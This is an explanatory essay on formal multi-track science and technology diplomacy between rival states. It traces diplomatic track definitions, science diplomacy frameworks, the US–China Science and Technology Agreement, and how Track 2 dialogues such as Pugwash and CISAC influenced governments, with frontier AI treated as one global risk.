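# Formal multi-track science and technology diplomacy as a response to global risks

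## Diplomatic tracks, science diplomacy and global risks

Formal multi-track science and technology diplomacy is a proposal for how rival states could manage shared dangers that few people outside science and engineering understand well, such as nuclear accidents, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments would set up a standing process in which scientists, former officials and serving officials work on the same danger in separate but connected meetings. Most elements of the proposal are old. Britain posted a physicist to Washington as its scientific representative in 1941, and American and Soviet scientists talked about nuclear weapons throughout the Cold War. Governments less often give such contacts a mandate (a written instruction that sets out what a body may discuss, whom it reports to and how long it will operate), link them to one another, and keep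 them going when relations turn bad.

### The tracks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part and for whom they speak. Track 1 talks are between serving officials who speak for their governments, usually whatever the setting. In 1967, for example, American and Soviet officials made progress towards the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on a hike near Lake Geneva. The hike counts as Track 1 because they could speak for their governments. *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained*, a short guide from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit that runs diplomatic dialogues itself, recounts the episode.

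In Track 1.5 dialogues, serving officials, often in a personal capacity, meet with non-official experts. Two American research institutes, first the Center for Strategic and International Studies and later the Pacific Forum, ran one such dialogue between China and the US on nuclear weapons from 2004 to 2019. It brought together think-tank experts, retired officials, and active government and military officers. The personal capacity is a useful fiction. An official can float an idea and hear the other side's reaction without the government having proposed anything. Jennifer Staats makes this point in the United States Institute of Peace's *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy* and adds that such meetings can continue when Track 1 breaks down.

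Track 2 means talks between non-officials (scientists, scholars, retired officials) about state policy. The usual example is Oslo, where contacts between Israelis and the Palestine Liberation Organization began as a Norwegian scholar's private initiative. Only the early contacts were Track 2, since official negotiators had taken over by the time the two sides signed the 1993 accords.

The numbering of diplomatic tracks goes back to Davidson and Montville (1981), in *Foreign Policy According to Freud*, an article on what Americans and Russians could usefully discuss. William Davidson was a psychiatrist and Joseph Montville an American diplomat, and their first definition of Track 2 seems to draw on psychiatry. It described unofficial, unstructured contact, "strategically optimistic, based on best case analysis", and assumed that people in conflict can respond to good will and reason. Looking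 back in *Track Two Diplomacy* (2006), Montville presented this definition alongside a more sober one from 1987, in which Track 2 helps official leaders by exploring solutions out of public view and without bargaining, but does not replace relations between governments.

John McDonald, a retired American ambassador, thought two tracks were too few. He expanded them to five in 1989 and then, with Louise Diamond, to nine in 1991: government, professional conflict resolution, business, private citizens, research and education, activism, religion, funding and the media. *Multi-Track Diplomacy* (Diamond and McDonald, 1996) treats the nine as one interlocking system, and McDonald argues in *The Institute for Multi-Track Diplomacy* that all of them must eventually work together if a peace is to last. The two founded an institute in 1992 to promote this approach, and its staff later worked in places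 like Cyprus and Kashmir. Other writers number the tracks differently. According to a report by FBA, a Swedish government agency for peace work, the peace researcher John Paul Lederach used Tracks I to III for levels of society, from top leaders down to the grass roots.

In science and technology, a multi-track process runs tracks 1, 1.5 and 2 on the same problem, with agreed ways of passing questions and results between them. It does not need nine tracks, because few people can say anything useful about a danger such as a laboratory accident.

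### Science diplomacy and its two frameworks

Science diplomacy is the use of science to serve foreign policy, or of foreign policy to serve science. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, had a foreign secretary in 1723, nearly sixty years before the British government did. The term "science diplomacy" spread much later, after the Royal Society published *New frontiers in science diplomacy* (2010), which came out of a meeting held with the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). The report divided the field into three dimensions.

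- **Science in diplomacy** is scientific advice to the people who make foreign policy. The best known case is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for which thousands of scientists review published research without pay.
- **Diplomacy for science** is the work governments do so that researchers can cooperate, for example on ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that needs money from many countries.
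- **Science for diplomacy** is scientific cooperation that governments want for its effect on relations. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, gave German and Israeli scientists some of their first contacts after the Second World War. The Royal Society placed Track 2 under this heading.

In 2010, the Royal Society wrote hopefully that scientific values "are the same the world over" and that science offers a non-ideological setting in which people from hostile countries can talk.

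In February 2025 the Royal Society and AAAS replaced the three dimensions with two, which their joint report *Science diplomacy in an era of disruption* (2025) calls "science impacting diplomacy" and "diplomacy impacting science". One reason was that people confused the three similar names and many activities fell under more than one dimension. This can't be the only reason, since the Royal Society's *Science diplomacy*, which summarises a November 2023 roundtable held to prepare the revision, still found the three dimensions useful and asked only for some clarification.

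World events were the more important reason. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the other seven members of the Arctic Council halted its work, and CERN later ended its cooperation agreement with Russia. The United States and China renewed their science and technology agreement but excluded AI and semiconductors. Stéphanie Balme, in Global Challenges' *Evolving Paradigms in Science and Tech Diplomacy* (2025), dates the turning point to the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments quarrelled with the World Health Organization and many citizens stopped trusting experts. By then, large technology companies, which the first framework had ignored, were dealing with foreign governments on their own behalf.

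The Royal Society and AAAS no longer assume that science diplomacy is good in itself. They now call it a tool that states and companies use for their own ends, and they count sanctions and visa bans among its forms. They also changed their view of dual-use knowledge, which can serve both protective or civilian ends and harmful or military ones. In 2010 they presented security controls mostly as barriers for scientists to overcome, but in 2025 they presented them as barriers to recognise and respect.

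The new pair of categories is simpler, but they still overlap, as the old ones did. The scheme places scientific cooperation that improves relations between countries under "science impacting diplomacy", yet it places research agreements that governments sign to improve relations under "diplomacy impacting science", along with Track 2. It also includes politicians and diplomats in "track-two" dialogues, so some of these dialogues are Track 1.5 in the sense given above. Because labels in this field are loose, it helps to check who took part when assessing a reported success of Track 2.

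Historians raise a more basic objection. In *Can science diplomacy keep up with a world in crisis?*, Robinson, Adamson and colleagues (2025) argue that the new framework oversimplifies the realities of power, politics and expertise, and that science diplomacy is a way of navigating complexity, not of producing harmony. A case from the programme of a July 2026 symposium by STAND (2026), a group of historians of science diplomacy, illustrates what the framework can miss. In the 1880s the European powers and the Ottoman Empire used a health council in Alexandria to set rules against cholera and plague for the Suez Canal. The doctors did real health work, but the council also protected European trade and found posts for European health officers. Mauro Capocci, who studied its records in Italian diplomatic archives, concludes that it created a de facto colonial system inside the Ottoman Empire.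 Either label of the 2025 framework would fit this council without showing who gained. *Science diplomacy in the twentieth century* (2025), an introduction to a set of historians' essays, similarly objects that sorting national approaches into types leaves out the motives and experiences that shaped them.

The objection seems right about the scheme but less fair to the surrounding text, much of which deals with national interest and corporate power. Two arrows between science and diplomacy can show the direction of influence but not how much each party has.

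In a paper for the same symposium, Daniel Gamito-Marques and Lif Jacobsen argue that the Cold War is a poor model for science diplomacy because two blocs dominated it, and that the years from 1870 to 1940, with several competing powers, are more typical. Much of the evidence for formal scientific talks between rivals comes from the Cold War. How far this weakens the case for the multi-track proposal depends on the risk. The Cold War precedent may apply reasonably well to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), because the United States and China build nearly all of it. It may not apply as well to dangerous pathogens, which laboratories in dozens of countries handle.

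Vaughan Turekian and Peter Gluckman, former science advisers to the American and New Zealand governments, ask in *Science Diplomacy and the Rise of Technopoles* (Issues in Science and Technology) whether science diplomacy should advance one country's security and economy or the good of all. They would like it to do both, but observe that it can no longer influence policy once it loses touch with national security and economic priorities. Rivals will therefore not get very far on a shared scientific outlook unless each government also sees some benefit to itself.

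### Global risks and the security dilemma

A risk is global when the harm can reach many countries wherever it starts and no state can control it alone. An earthquake that kills a hundred thousand people may not meet this definition, because it can remain a matter for one government and those who come to help. An engineered pathogen that escapes from a laboratory can spread by air travel, so every country's safety depends partly on the most careless laboratory anywhere. A frontier AI model poses a global risk if people can copy or misuse it far from where it was built, or if its developers lose control of it. Experts disagree about how likely developers are to lose control, but the definition does not require a risk to be likely.

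Rivals thus have reason both to cooperate and to fear each other, and the fear can grow even when neither side means harm. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950.

1. No authority above states protects them, so each looks after its own safety.
2. One state builds missiles, purely to deter an attack.
3. Its rival can count some of the missiles but cannot see the intention, and a missile that deters can also strike first.
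4. The rival prepares for the worse possibility and builds missiles too.
5. The first state takes this as a sign of hostility and builds more.

Both end up poorer and less safe than they began.

Uncertainty about the other side's weapons, as well as its intentions, speeds up the spiral. If two states have 100 missiles each, but each knows only that the other has between 100 and 200, cautious planners on both sides will build up to 200. If their estimates are still uncertain by a factor of two, they will then build up to 400. With an error of only a tenth, each side would add ten missiles in the first round instead of a hundred. This example is simplified, since real governments also build weapons for prestige, for jobs or because they want to attack, but something like it has happened. In the late 1950s many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range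 missiles. By the time satellite photographs settled the question, the United States had already accelerated its own programme.

Inspectors can count missiles, but they may not be able to tell what a biological laboratory is for, even after seeing everything in it, because developing vaccines against a dangerous virus takes much of the same equipment and skill as a weapons programme. AI is hard to verify for a different reason. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the images don't show what the models inside can do. Diplomats need specialists to help settle such questions, and those specialists are of limited use if only one side trusts them.

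Better information will not stop every race. If the rival really is ahead or intends to attack, accurate figures will confirm the fear. Details that reassure a rival may also help it copy a technology or find a weak point. Technical talks can help most when fears are exaggerated, but neither government can be sure beforehand whether its own fears are.

### The proposal

The proposal is that rival governments should set up, by written mandate, a process that addresses one shared danger through several linked tracks and survives changes of government and periods of poor relations. It has four parts. Unofficial dialogues, on Tracks 1.5 and 2, let scientists and former officials try out ideas that no government is ready to endorse. Expert groups are government-appointed specialists who settle technical questions for negotiators. Scientific assessments are periodic reports in which experts from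 many states set out what is known about the risk. Alert channels are standing lines that states use to warn each other of incidents or ask about them. Agreed procedures carry questions and results between the parts, so that a doubt raised in an unofficial dialogue can become a task for an expert group, and the experts' findings can reach negotiators. Scientists in such a process give up some of the freedom and speed of ordinary exchange in return for a hearing in government. The US–China talks on AI of 2026 are the main current test of whether rivals will accept this trade-off.

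## What formality adds to scientific exchange, and what it costs

Most scientific contact between rival countries takes place without any diplomatic process. Researchers write papers together, visit each other's laboratories, meet at conferences and exchange emails on their own initiative. A formal process has to achieve more than this informal exchange, or it only adds paperwork and political risk.

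### What informal exchange already delivers

Researchers in the United States and China wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in about a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to Georgetown University data in The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). They also work together on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm. China overtook Britain in 2017 as American researchers' most common foreign partner on AI safety papers and stayed ahead through 2022, the last year with complete data, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues' *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025).

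That lead is less impressive than it sounds, because it covers only the minority of American AI safety papers that had a foreign co-author, and because China produces far more of this research than other possible partners. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* page counts 11,829 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 with an author at an American organisation, 6,772 with one in China and 2,588 with one in Germany, the next country on the list. Americans who chose co-authors without regard to nationality would still write more papers with Chinese colleagues than with German ones.

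Joint papers contain only what both authors are free to publish. They spread methods and vocabulary, and researchers can use them to judge who on the other side is competent. But a government can't learn from them what has just gone wrong in a foreign laboratory, and no official has to read them.

Informal exchange is also vulnerable to politics. In 2015, Chinese researchers became Americans' most frequent foreign co-authors across all fields of science, but joint publications have fallen since 2018. In CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, Deborah Seligsohn and Scott Kennedy link the fall to worsening relations and to the China Initiative, a programme of US Justice Department investigations. They say such investigations particularly targeted American scientists of Chinese origin.

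### Degrees of formality

A joint paper is one of the least formal kinds of scientific cooperation. Two researchers choose each other and the question, and answer only to a journal. A dialogue between national academies of science is more formal, because the academies pick delegations and settle an agenda, and usually have some standing with their governments. Vaughan Turekian and Peter Gluckman recall in Issues in Science and Technology that the US National Academy of Sciences helped mediate the Obama administration's intended rapprochement with Cuba.

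An intergovernmental agreement binds the governments that sign it, usually for a fixed term. A treaty body is more formal, with permanent members, rules of procedure and regular meetings. The parties to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, for example, still meet to adopt common measures, and they may inspect each other's stations.

Cooperation can become more formal over time. Turekian and Gluckman trace the Antarctic Treaty to the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide research programme led by scientists. The example slightly overstates the role of informal science, since governments paid for most of the Antarctic stations and so had a stake from the start.

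Formality also has several features, and an arrangement can have some without others. The original text of the US–China Science and Technology Agreement, reproduced in full in the USC U.S.-China Institute's *U.S.-China Agreement on Scientific and Technological Exchange* (1979), set out a mandate and a fixed term but required no one to reply. On most features, the agreement falls between informal exchange and the multi-track process that advocates of formality have in mind.

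| Feature | Informal exchange | US–China agreement, 1979 text | Formal multi-track process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | None | Seven broad fields, plus any others both sides accept | Written, for one shared danger |
| Choice of participants | Researchers choose each other | Agencies, universities and other bodies find partners; governments name a Joint Commission | Governments name officials and experts; organisers invite the unofficial participants |
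| Agenda | Whatever interests the researchers | The Joint Commission plans and coordinates | Governments set questions; unofficial dialogues can propose more |
| Confidentiality | By personal trust | Results open to scientists everywhere unless partners agree otherwise | Rules for each track, fixed in advance |
| Record | Papers and letters | Written accords for each project | Agreed summaries that pass between tracks |
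| Reporting line | None | The Joint Commission and one lead agency in each capital | A named office in each government |
| Funding | Grants and universities | Partners divide costs case by case, if money is available | A standing budget |
| Duration | As long as the researchers care to continue | Five years, renewable | Standing, with reviews |
| Duty of governments to respond | None | None, beyond "best efforts" on entry and access | A reply by a set date, even if it is a refusal |

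Formality can both help and harm confidentiality. A private conversation between two scientists leaves no minutes, but either of them can repeat it, and a government can question them about it afterwards. A formal process can set rules against both, but it also creates documents that can leak or that a legislature can demand.

### The US–China Science and Technology Agreement

Scientific exchange between the United States and China began small and informal. The countries had no diplomatic relations for most of the 1970s, and scientists travelled between them partly because officials could not. DeMarco (2024) argues in *From Collaboration to Controversy* that the two governments then made science the subject of their first major agreement because it was politically safe. Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the agreement on 31 January 1979, a few weeks after the countries established relations.

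Both sides had motives beyond science. American officials wanted a stronger China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, and they hoped to sell it technology and buy its oil. China wanted help with modernisation. Although China had more to gain scientifically, it refused to expand cooperation until diplomatic relations were in place. DeMarco attributes this to China's hope for American concessions over Taiwan and to the technology other Western countries were already offering.

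China wrote the first draft of its science and technology agreement with the United States, modeling it on its agreements with France and West Germany. That may be why the text covered universities and other institutions, when most such American agreements covered only governments. The agreement provided no funding and imposed few obligations. The Joint Commission was supposed to meet once a year, but it typically held full meetings every two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024). Agencies settled the practical details in about 30 protocols and 40 sub-agreements, on subjects from crops to nuclear safety.

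Seligsohn and Kennedy credit this cooperation with a long study that helped prevent millions of birth defects, and with influenza surveillance that improved the seasonal vaccine. It is hard to know how much of this would have happened without the agreement. The Congressional Research Service reports that even the agreement's advocates say it guides cooperation but does not require any.

The failures matter more for global risks. China reportedly withheld influenza strains that American vaccine makers needed, and in 2019 it cut off access to US-funded coronavirus work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Under the agreement, which was in force in 2019, both governments had promised their best efforts to provide access to institutions, data and materials. They had not set a deadline or required each other to explain a refusal.

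For decades the governments renewed the agreement every five years as a formality, but difficulties began before it lapsed in 2024. The agreement ended on 26 October 2017 with no successor in place, and the two sides revived it only at the end of January 2018, through a protocol. The U.S. Department of State's *Scientific and Technological Cooperation* (2018) reproduces the protocol, which took effect retroactively from the day after the agreement had ended. Later that year the two sides renewed the agreement for five years with new terms on intellectual property.

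By the time that renewal ran out on 27 August 2023, American opinion had split. Two Stanford physicists, Steve Kivelson and Peter Michelson, wrote to President Biden in favour of renewal, and more than a thousand scientists endorsed their letter (Jamir 2024). The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party said the agreement gave China access to dual-use research and urged the administration to let it expire. The governments extended the agreement twice, by six months each time, and then let it lapse on 27 August 2024.

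On 13 December 2024, China and the United States signed a protocol extending their science and technology agreement for five years, and again backdated the extension to the day the agreement had lapsed, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024). The backdating formally closed the gap, but for fifteen weeks no one could be sure the agreement would be renewed.

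The new version of the US-China science and technology agreement is much narrower. It covers only basic research and excludes work on critical and emerging technologies (McKenzie, 2024, *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*). It also applies only to work between governments, whereas the 1979 text encouraged universities to take part, and it leaves out the social sciences and humanities.

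In return for renewing the agreement, the United States obtained several safeguards. An annex covers access to government data on equal terms. According to the South China Morning Post, the provisions on settling disputes are stronger, and American agencies must review joint projects among themselves. Energy Daily reports an exit clause for use if the other side does not comply. Seligsohn and Kennedy quote two provisions on researchers' safety as evidence of change, but only one is new. Under the new one, neither government "should" arbitrarily detain or harass researchers or bar them from leaving, though "should" is normally weaker than "shall" in agreements of this kind. The other provision, on prompt entry, exit and access, repeats Article 7 of the 1979 text almost word for word.

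China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), by a specialist in Chinese intellectual property law, finds more weaknesses. The English text makes cooperation subject to "laws and regulations", but the Chinese text uses a term for lower-level rules. The author fears that this could let officials use minor decrees to undo the terms on who owns inventions. The two sides also chose not to exchange information about patents that result from joint work, which is odd because patents are at the centre of the American complaint. US officials said in 2017 that China had commercialised more than 400 patents tied to projects under the agreement, with no commercial benefit to the United States.

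There is little evidence that either government has made much use of the new protocol, whose text appeared only in April 2025. McKenzie (2025) reported in *State Department Poised to Close S&T Cooperation Office* that, in the same month, staff at the State Department office that negotiates such agreements learned that the department would probably close it. The office had about 20 people, and the agreement with China is one of those that do not renew automatically. Seligsohn and Kennedy (2025) described cooperation between the two governments as highly constrained. They also pointed to new guidance from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, that stopped grant recipients from sharing the money with foreign partners.

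In April 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked whether the State Department tracked the sub-agreements. The department replied that it did, but that each agency decided which ones to report, as the committee noted in June (House Oversight Committee, 2026). The committee then asked Congress's audit office to find out how many sub-agreements with China exist. Congress is partly to blame, because in 2016 it repealed a 2002 law's requirement for regular reports on how the agreement benefited China.

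When the two presidents met in September 2026, they agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists these among the results of the visit and does not mention the science agreement. The governments had excluded emerging technologies from their main framework for scientific cooperation, so they had to build a new one for AI, which worried them more than any other technology.

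### The case for a formal process

Informal ties belong to particular people. Turekian and Gluckman give the example of Ernest Moniz, the American energy secretary, and Ali Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, whose long-standing professional relationship helped their governments reach the nuclear agreement under Obama. The relationship helped because both men happened to hold the right posts at the time, which no one can plan. A formal process attaches the relationship to the posts, so a successor inherits the contacts, the files and the next meeting date.

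The science agreement did provide some of this continuity. It lasted, with short gaps, under eight American presidents, and its text was so general that it could stay in place while policy changed. In 1981, for instance, the Reagan administration eased export restrictions on China without having to amend it. But a fixed term also gives opponents a scheduled opportunity to fight renewal. John Moolenaar, who chaired the House China committee, called the December 2024 renewal an attempt to tie the hands of the incoming administration. Supporters want a standing process to outlast elections, but newly elected politicians can see that as a defect.

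A mandate also protects the scientists who take part. A biologist who discusses a dangerous virus with a colleague in a rival country may later have to explain the conversation to an employer, a funder or a prosecutor, which is easier with evidence that the government wanted it to take place. China had read the 1979 agreement as support for all scientific cooperation, including that of universities. The 2024 protocol offers less of this protection to private participants, who probably need it most. China IPR argues that they are often more exposed than government participants when relations are bad. Seligsohn and Kennedy suggest that universities could publicly declare that they follow the agreement's principles, which would be easy but would not stop an investigation.

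The protection had limits even under the old text. Joint publications fell from 2018, while the agreement was still in force and encouraged contacts between universities.

Formality can also oblige someone to respond to scientists' findings, which is the benefit scientists would find hardest to get in any other way. In *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues surveyed experts on AI governance, who rated researchers and civil society groups as the most trustworthy participants but thought they lacked the power to shape results. Suppose that American and Chinese researchers agree that a certain safety test is unreliable. They can publish this, but neither government has to respond. Under a mandate, a named office in each capital would have to say by a set date whether it accepted the finding and what it would do. A government could still reject the finding, but it could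 not claim to be unaware of it.

The Joint Commission set up under the 1979 agreement could recommend measures, but the governments had no duty to respond and were free to ignore them. The agreement is therefore weak evidence against imposing such a duty, but good evidence that governments will sign a broad agreement without accepting one.

### The case for keeping exchange informal

Scientists speak more freely when they speak only for themselves. A researcher who mentions over dinner that their laboratory's air filters failed last year is sharing a professional worry. In a meeting with minutes and a government delegation, the same remark becomes an official admission that the other side may use. Governments know this and tend to send people who will not make such remarks. Participants in a formal meeting may therefore share less information, even if they are better placed.

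Governments benefit from informality too because, as with Track 1.5 talks, they can disown a contact that becomes embarrassing. The drawback is that they can also deny having heard the result.

Speed may matter most for AI. Two researchers can start work on a joint paper within days. The US and Chinese governments had an agreement that was due to expire in August 2023, and they took almost sixteen months from that date to agree on changes to it. The text was published four months later. Developers can release several generations of models in that time, so an expert group that had to wait that long for a mandate would begin by studying systems that few people still used.

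Informal exchange also has no single office that can be closed and no agreement whose renewal can be blocked. This helps it survive when governments quarrel, though some formal arrangements have survived too. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student essay, argues that joint research on AI governance grew under the second Trump administration while cooperation on policy broke down. The September 2026 agreement has since made the second half of that claim out of date. The essay's examples show that unofficial contact can survive a political freeze, but some of that contact took place in organised meetings, which are much more formal than a joint paper. One was a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University that produced a shared glossary of AI terms.

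A formal process also changes how others see the scientists in it. The Royal Society and AAAS warned in 2025 against calling almost any international collaboration "science diplomacy", partly because this blurs the line between scientists and diplomats. A scientist who joins a national delegation may afterwards find it harder to persuade foreign colleagues that a question is purely scientific. Once contacts appear on an official list, hostile legislators can examine them one by one, as they are now trying to do with the sub-agreements.

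An exchange can be less informal for one side than for the other, which advocates of informality sometimes overlook. China IPR cites a Chinese regulation of 1986 that in some circumstances requires Chinese scholars abroad to tell their embassy about inventions they might patent. An American may regard a collaboration as private when the Chinese partner has to report on it. American universities also have research-security rules, meant to keep sensitive work from foreign states. When both governments are already watching, a written mandate may reduce candour less than its critics fear.

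### Which tasks suit which form

The value of formality depends largely on whether a task can succeed without a government decision. Basic research can, and so can the early search for ideas, when most suggestions will be wrong and nobody should have to defend them officially. Researchers can also agree on definitions by themselves. Ebner and colleagues consider shared risk categories and incident reporting to be among the most feasible forms of near-term cooperation on AI, because participants need not reveal sensitive details.

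Incident reporting, however, covers two tasks. One is collecting reports of past accidents and looking for patterns, which researchers in several countries can do without any mandate. The other is warning another government about an accident still in progress. That warning has to reach an official who is on duty and has the authority to act, and the official needs good reason to believe that it comes from the government named as its sender.

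Access to virus samples also needs a formal arrangement, because a ministry can overrule any promise its scientists make. Verification, which means checking by agreed methods that a state is doing what it promised, needs one too. Bucknall and colleagues think research on AI verification methods may be particularly suitable for cooperation between rivals, and this research can begin with joint papers. But inspectors cannot use the methods on a real data centre until governments let them in.

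DeMarco suggests that a narrower science agreement might be better at building ties, since it would avoid the most sensitive subjects. That is plausible if the aim is good relations, but when the aim is to manage a particular danger, the sensitive subject is usually the danger itself, so the agreement has to cover it.

Few people on either side of this dispute want only one form. Ebner and colleagues describe informal diplomacy as a bridge to binding rules, not a substitute for them, and Turekian and Gluckman see official and unofficial efforts as increasingly intertwined. The two sides still disagree, largely about how often governments act on informal results without being obliged to. If governments often do, a light arrangement with a few well-connected scientists may be enough, and the drawbacks of a mandate are hard to justify. But if they rarely do, most of the good ideas that come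 from candid, quick informal talks will not be used.

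## How unofficial dialogues reach governments

Governments sometimes act on what scientists and former officials tell each other in private, though they are free to ignore it. Researchers call it "transfer" when an idea or finding from an unofficial dialogue makes its way into government decisions. Organisers can set up a dialogue in ways that make transfer more likely, but a lot depends on things they cannot control, such as who wins the next election.

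### A dialogue from start to finish

A dialogue needs a sponsor. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, has paid for several US–China dialogues. It estimates that a session usually costs $100,000 to $300,000, including flights, hotels, meals and preparation. Governments also pay for dialogues. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency spent about $5 million over 15 years on nuclear dialogues with China, according to CGSR, a research centre at an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The other side may suspect that whoever pays is trying to manipulate it, so Founders Pledge recommends funders from neutral countries, or several funders together.

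The organiser then looks for a partner institution in the rival country. For the nuclear dialogue that ran from 2004 to 2019, the Pacific Forum worked with two Chinese think tanks. *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* (Santoro, 2022) notes that one has ties to the People's Liberation Army and the other to the Foreign Ministry. These ties made the talks more official than they looked, but also gave participants a fairly direct channel to two institutions with a say in Chinese nuclear policy.

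The partners choose participants who know the subject and can get a hearing from officials, preferably with participants of similar rank on both sides. Expertise in the wrong subject does not help. The National Academies' *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* describes a US–Soviet dialogue on economics in which the Soviet side tried and failed to involve its leading engineers in discussions of macroeconomics.

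Many dialogues follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it or who else was there. In practice the rule mainly keeps remarks out of the press, though a strict reading would also stop participants from telling their own ministry who said what. Organisers told Founders Pledge that both sides expect participants to brief their governments, and even expect some to be collecting intelligence.

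Participants often circulate papers before meetings. If one delegation keeps arriving with detailed research and the other with none, the second may be embarrassed into starting its own. A joint technical paper takes more work, because the two sides have to agree on terms, data and a method before they can compare conclusions. They also have to write down exactly where they still disagree. Officials who did not attend can then check the reasoning.

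In formal sessions, Chinese participants often read out statements that follow the official line. Organisers and participants told Founders Pledge that people speak more frankly over dinner or at the bar, so the charity defends spending on good hotels and evening drinks. Their account is plausible, but they attend these dinners themselves and may have an interest in justifying the expense.

After the meeting, organisers may discuss with their own side which claims to believe. Participants then brief officials, either in writing or in informal conversations with former colleagues. A single meeting can deliver a message but rarely produces an answer, so another session follows, ideally with the same people, at which each side can report how its government reacted.

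### Proposals that governments try out

Ideas from unofficial dialogues reach governments by five main routes. Participants take office or brief officials. Governments use the dialogues to float proposals. The two sides develop a shared vocabulary, and participants publish texts they agree on. Floated proposals are the easiest to trace because an official can later say what became of them.

The best known example comes from the Pugwash conferences, private meetings, begun in 1957, between scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Around 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests and needed a way to tell secret underground explosions from earthquakes. The Americans wanted to send inspectors, whom the Soviets regarded as potential spies. Pugwash participants suggested sealed automatic earthquake detectors, or "black boxes", that could operate on Soviet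 soil without foreign staff. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, and Glenn Seaborg, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, credited Pugwash with a breakthrough.

In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to Kennedy offering to accept three such stations and two or three inspections a year. The two governments could not agree on the number of inspections and settled for a limited treaty in 1963 (Arms Control Association, 2025). It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. The black-box idea had clearly passed from unofficial dialogue to governments, but they reached agreement by leaving out underground tests, which the boxes were meant to monitor.

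Founders Pledge argues that the proposal still helped get deadlocked talks moving. It may have, but the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and public alarm about radioactive fallout also gave both leaders strong reasons to settle.

In the Pugwash case governments took up an idea that came from scientists, but governments can also start the process themselves. China cut off military talks with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on the National Security Council at the time, recalls in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that "we floated some ideas in Track Two dialogues" about how the talks might resume, at what level and on what topics. American officials then took the ideas back into formal channels and negotiated there. At their summit in California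 in November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to restart the talks.

This evidence is better than most because the official responsible describes what the government did. Beran is about to become president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs Track 2 dialogues, so she has some interest in their reputation. But she claims only that officials used the dialogues to prepare, not that the military talks would have stayed suspended without them. Both governments wanted a successful summit, and in October 2023 China had dismissed its defence minister, Li Shangfu, whose place on an American sanctions list had been an obstacle to meetings. Track 2 probably saved the negotiators time by showing which formats China would accept, but there is little sign that it changed either government's mind about whether to talk. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, makes a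 stronger claim about a related case. He told NPR that the two presidents' 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons was possible only because of years of Track 2.

### Participants with access to power

Some participants later take office. Henry Kissinger attended several Pugwash meetings in the 1960s, and in Prague in 1967 a Czech participant with intelligence connections, Antonín Šnejdárek, told him that the Soviets feared an American rapprochement with China. Two years later Kissinger became Nixon's national security adviser and began to work towards one. Founders Pledge, which retells this story from a biography of Kissinger, doubts that Pugwash was decisive. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and any competent adviser might have seen the opportunity.

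The academies' talks on arms control offer a stronger case. In 1980 the US National Academy of Sciences set up a Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) to meet with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The National Academies say that the two governments were not discussing these subjects at the time. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov, who became chair of the Soviet group in 1982, recalled that the two committees met twice a year (Russian Peace and Democracy, *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow*, 1997). He was well placed to relay the discussions to Soviet leaders, as a vice president of the Soviet Academy and a technical adviser on weapons programmes to the Communist Party's Central Committee.

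In August 1983 the Soviet Union stopped testing anti-satellite weapons and proposed a treaty against them at the United Nations. Physics Today reported in 1989 that discussions between the academies had helped persuade Moscow to stop. The draft treaty also drew substantially on a model by two American physicists, one of whom, Richard Garwin, took part in the CISAC talks.

Velikhov's influence grew when Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. That October Velikhov told the American physicist Frank von Hippel that the Soviet Union would let foreigners put earthquake detectors around its main nuclear test site, a larger concession than Pugwash had sought in the early 1960s. The Soviet Academy signed an agreement with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. By July 1986, US seismologists were taking measurements less than 200 kilometres from the site, despite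 strong opposition in the Politburo. In August a congressman held up the first recording in the House of Representatives, which voted for a one-year halt to all but the smallest American tests if the Soviet halt continued.

This account comes from *An appreciation* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025), a tribute to Velikhov by four people who worked with him and are not neutral about his importance, but the visits and the vote are on record. American testing continued until 1992 despite the vote. CISAC did not arrange the visits, but it had helped bring Velikhov together with American arms control experts some years before he had a leader willing to use what he had learned from them.

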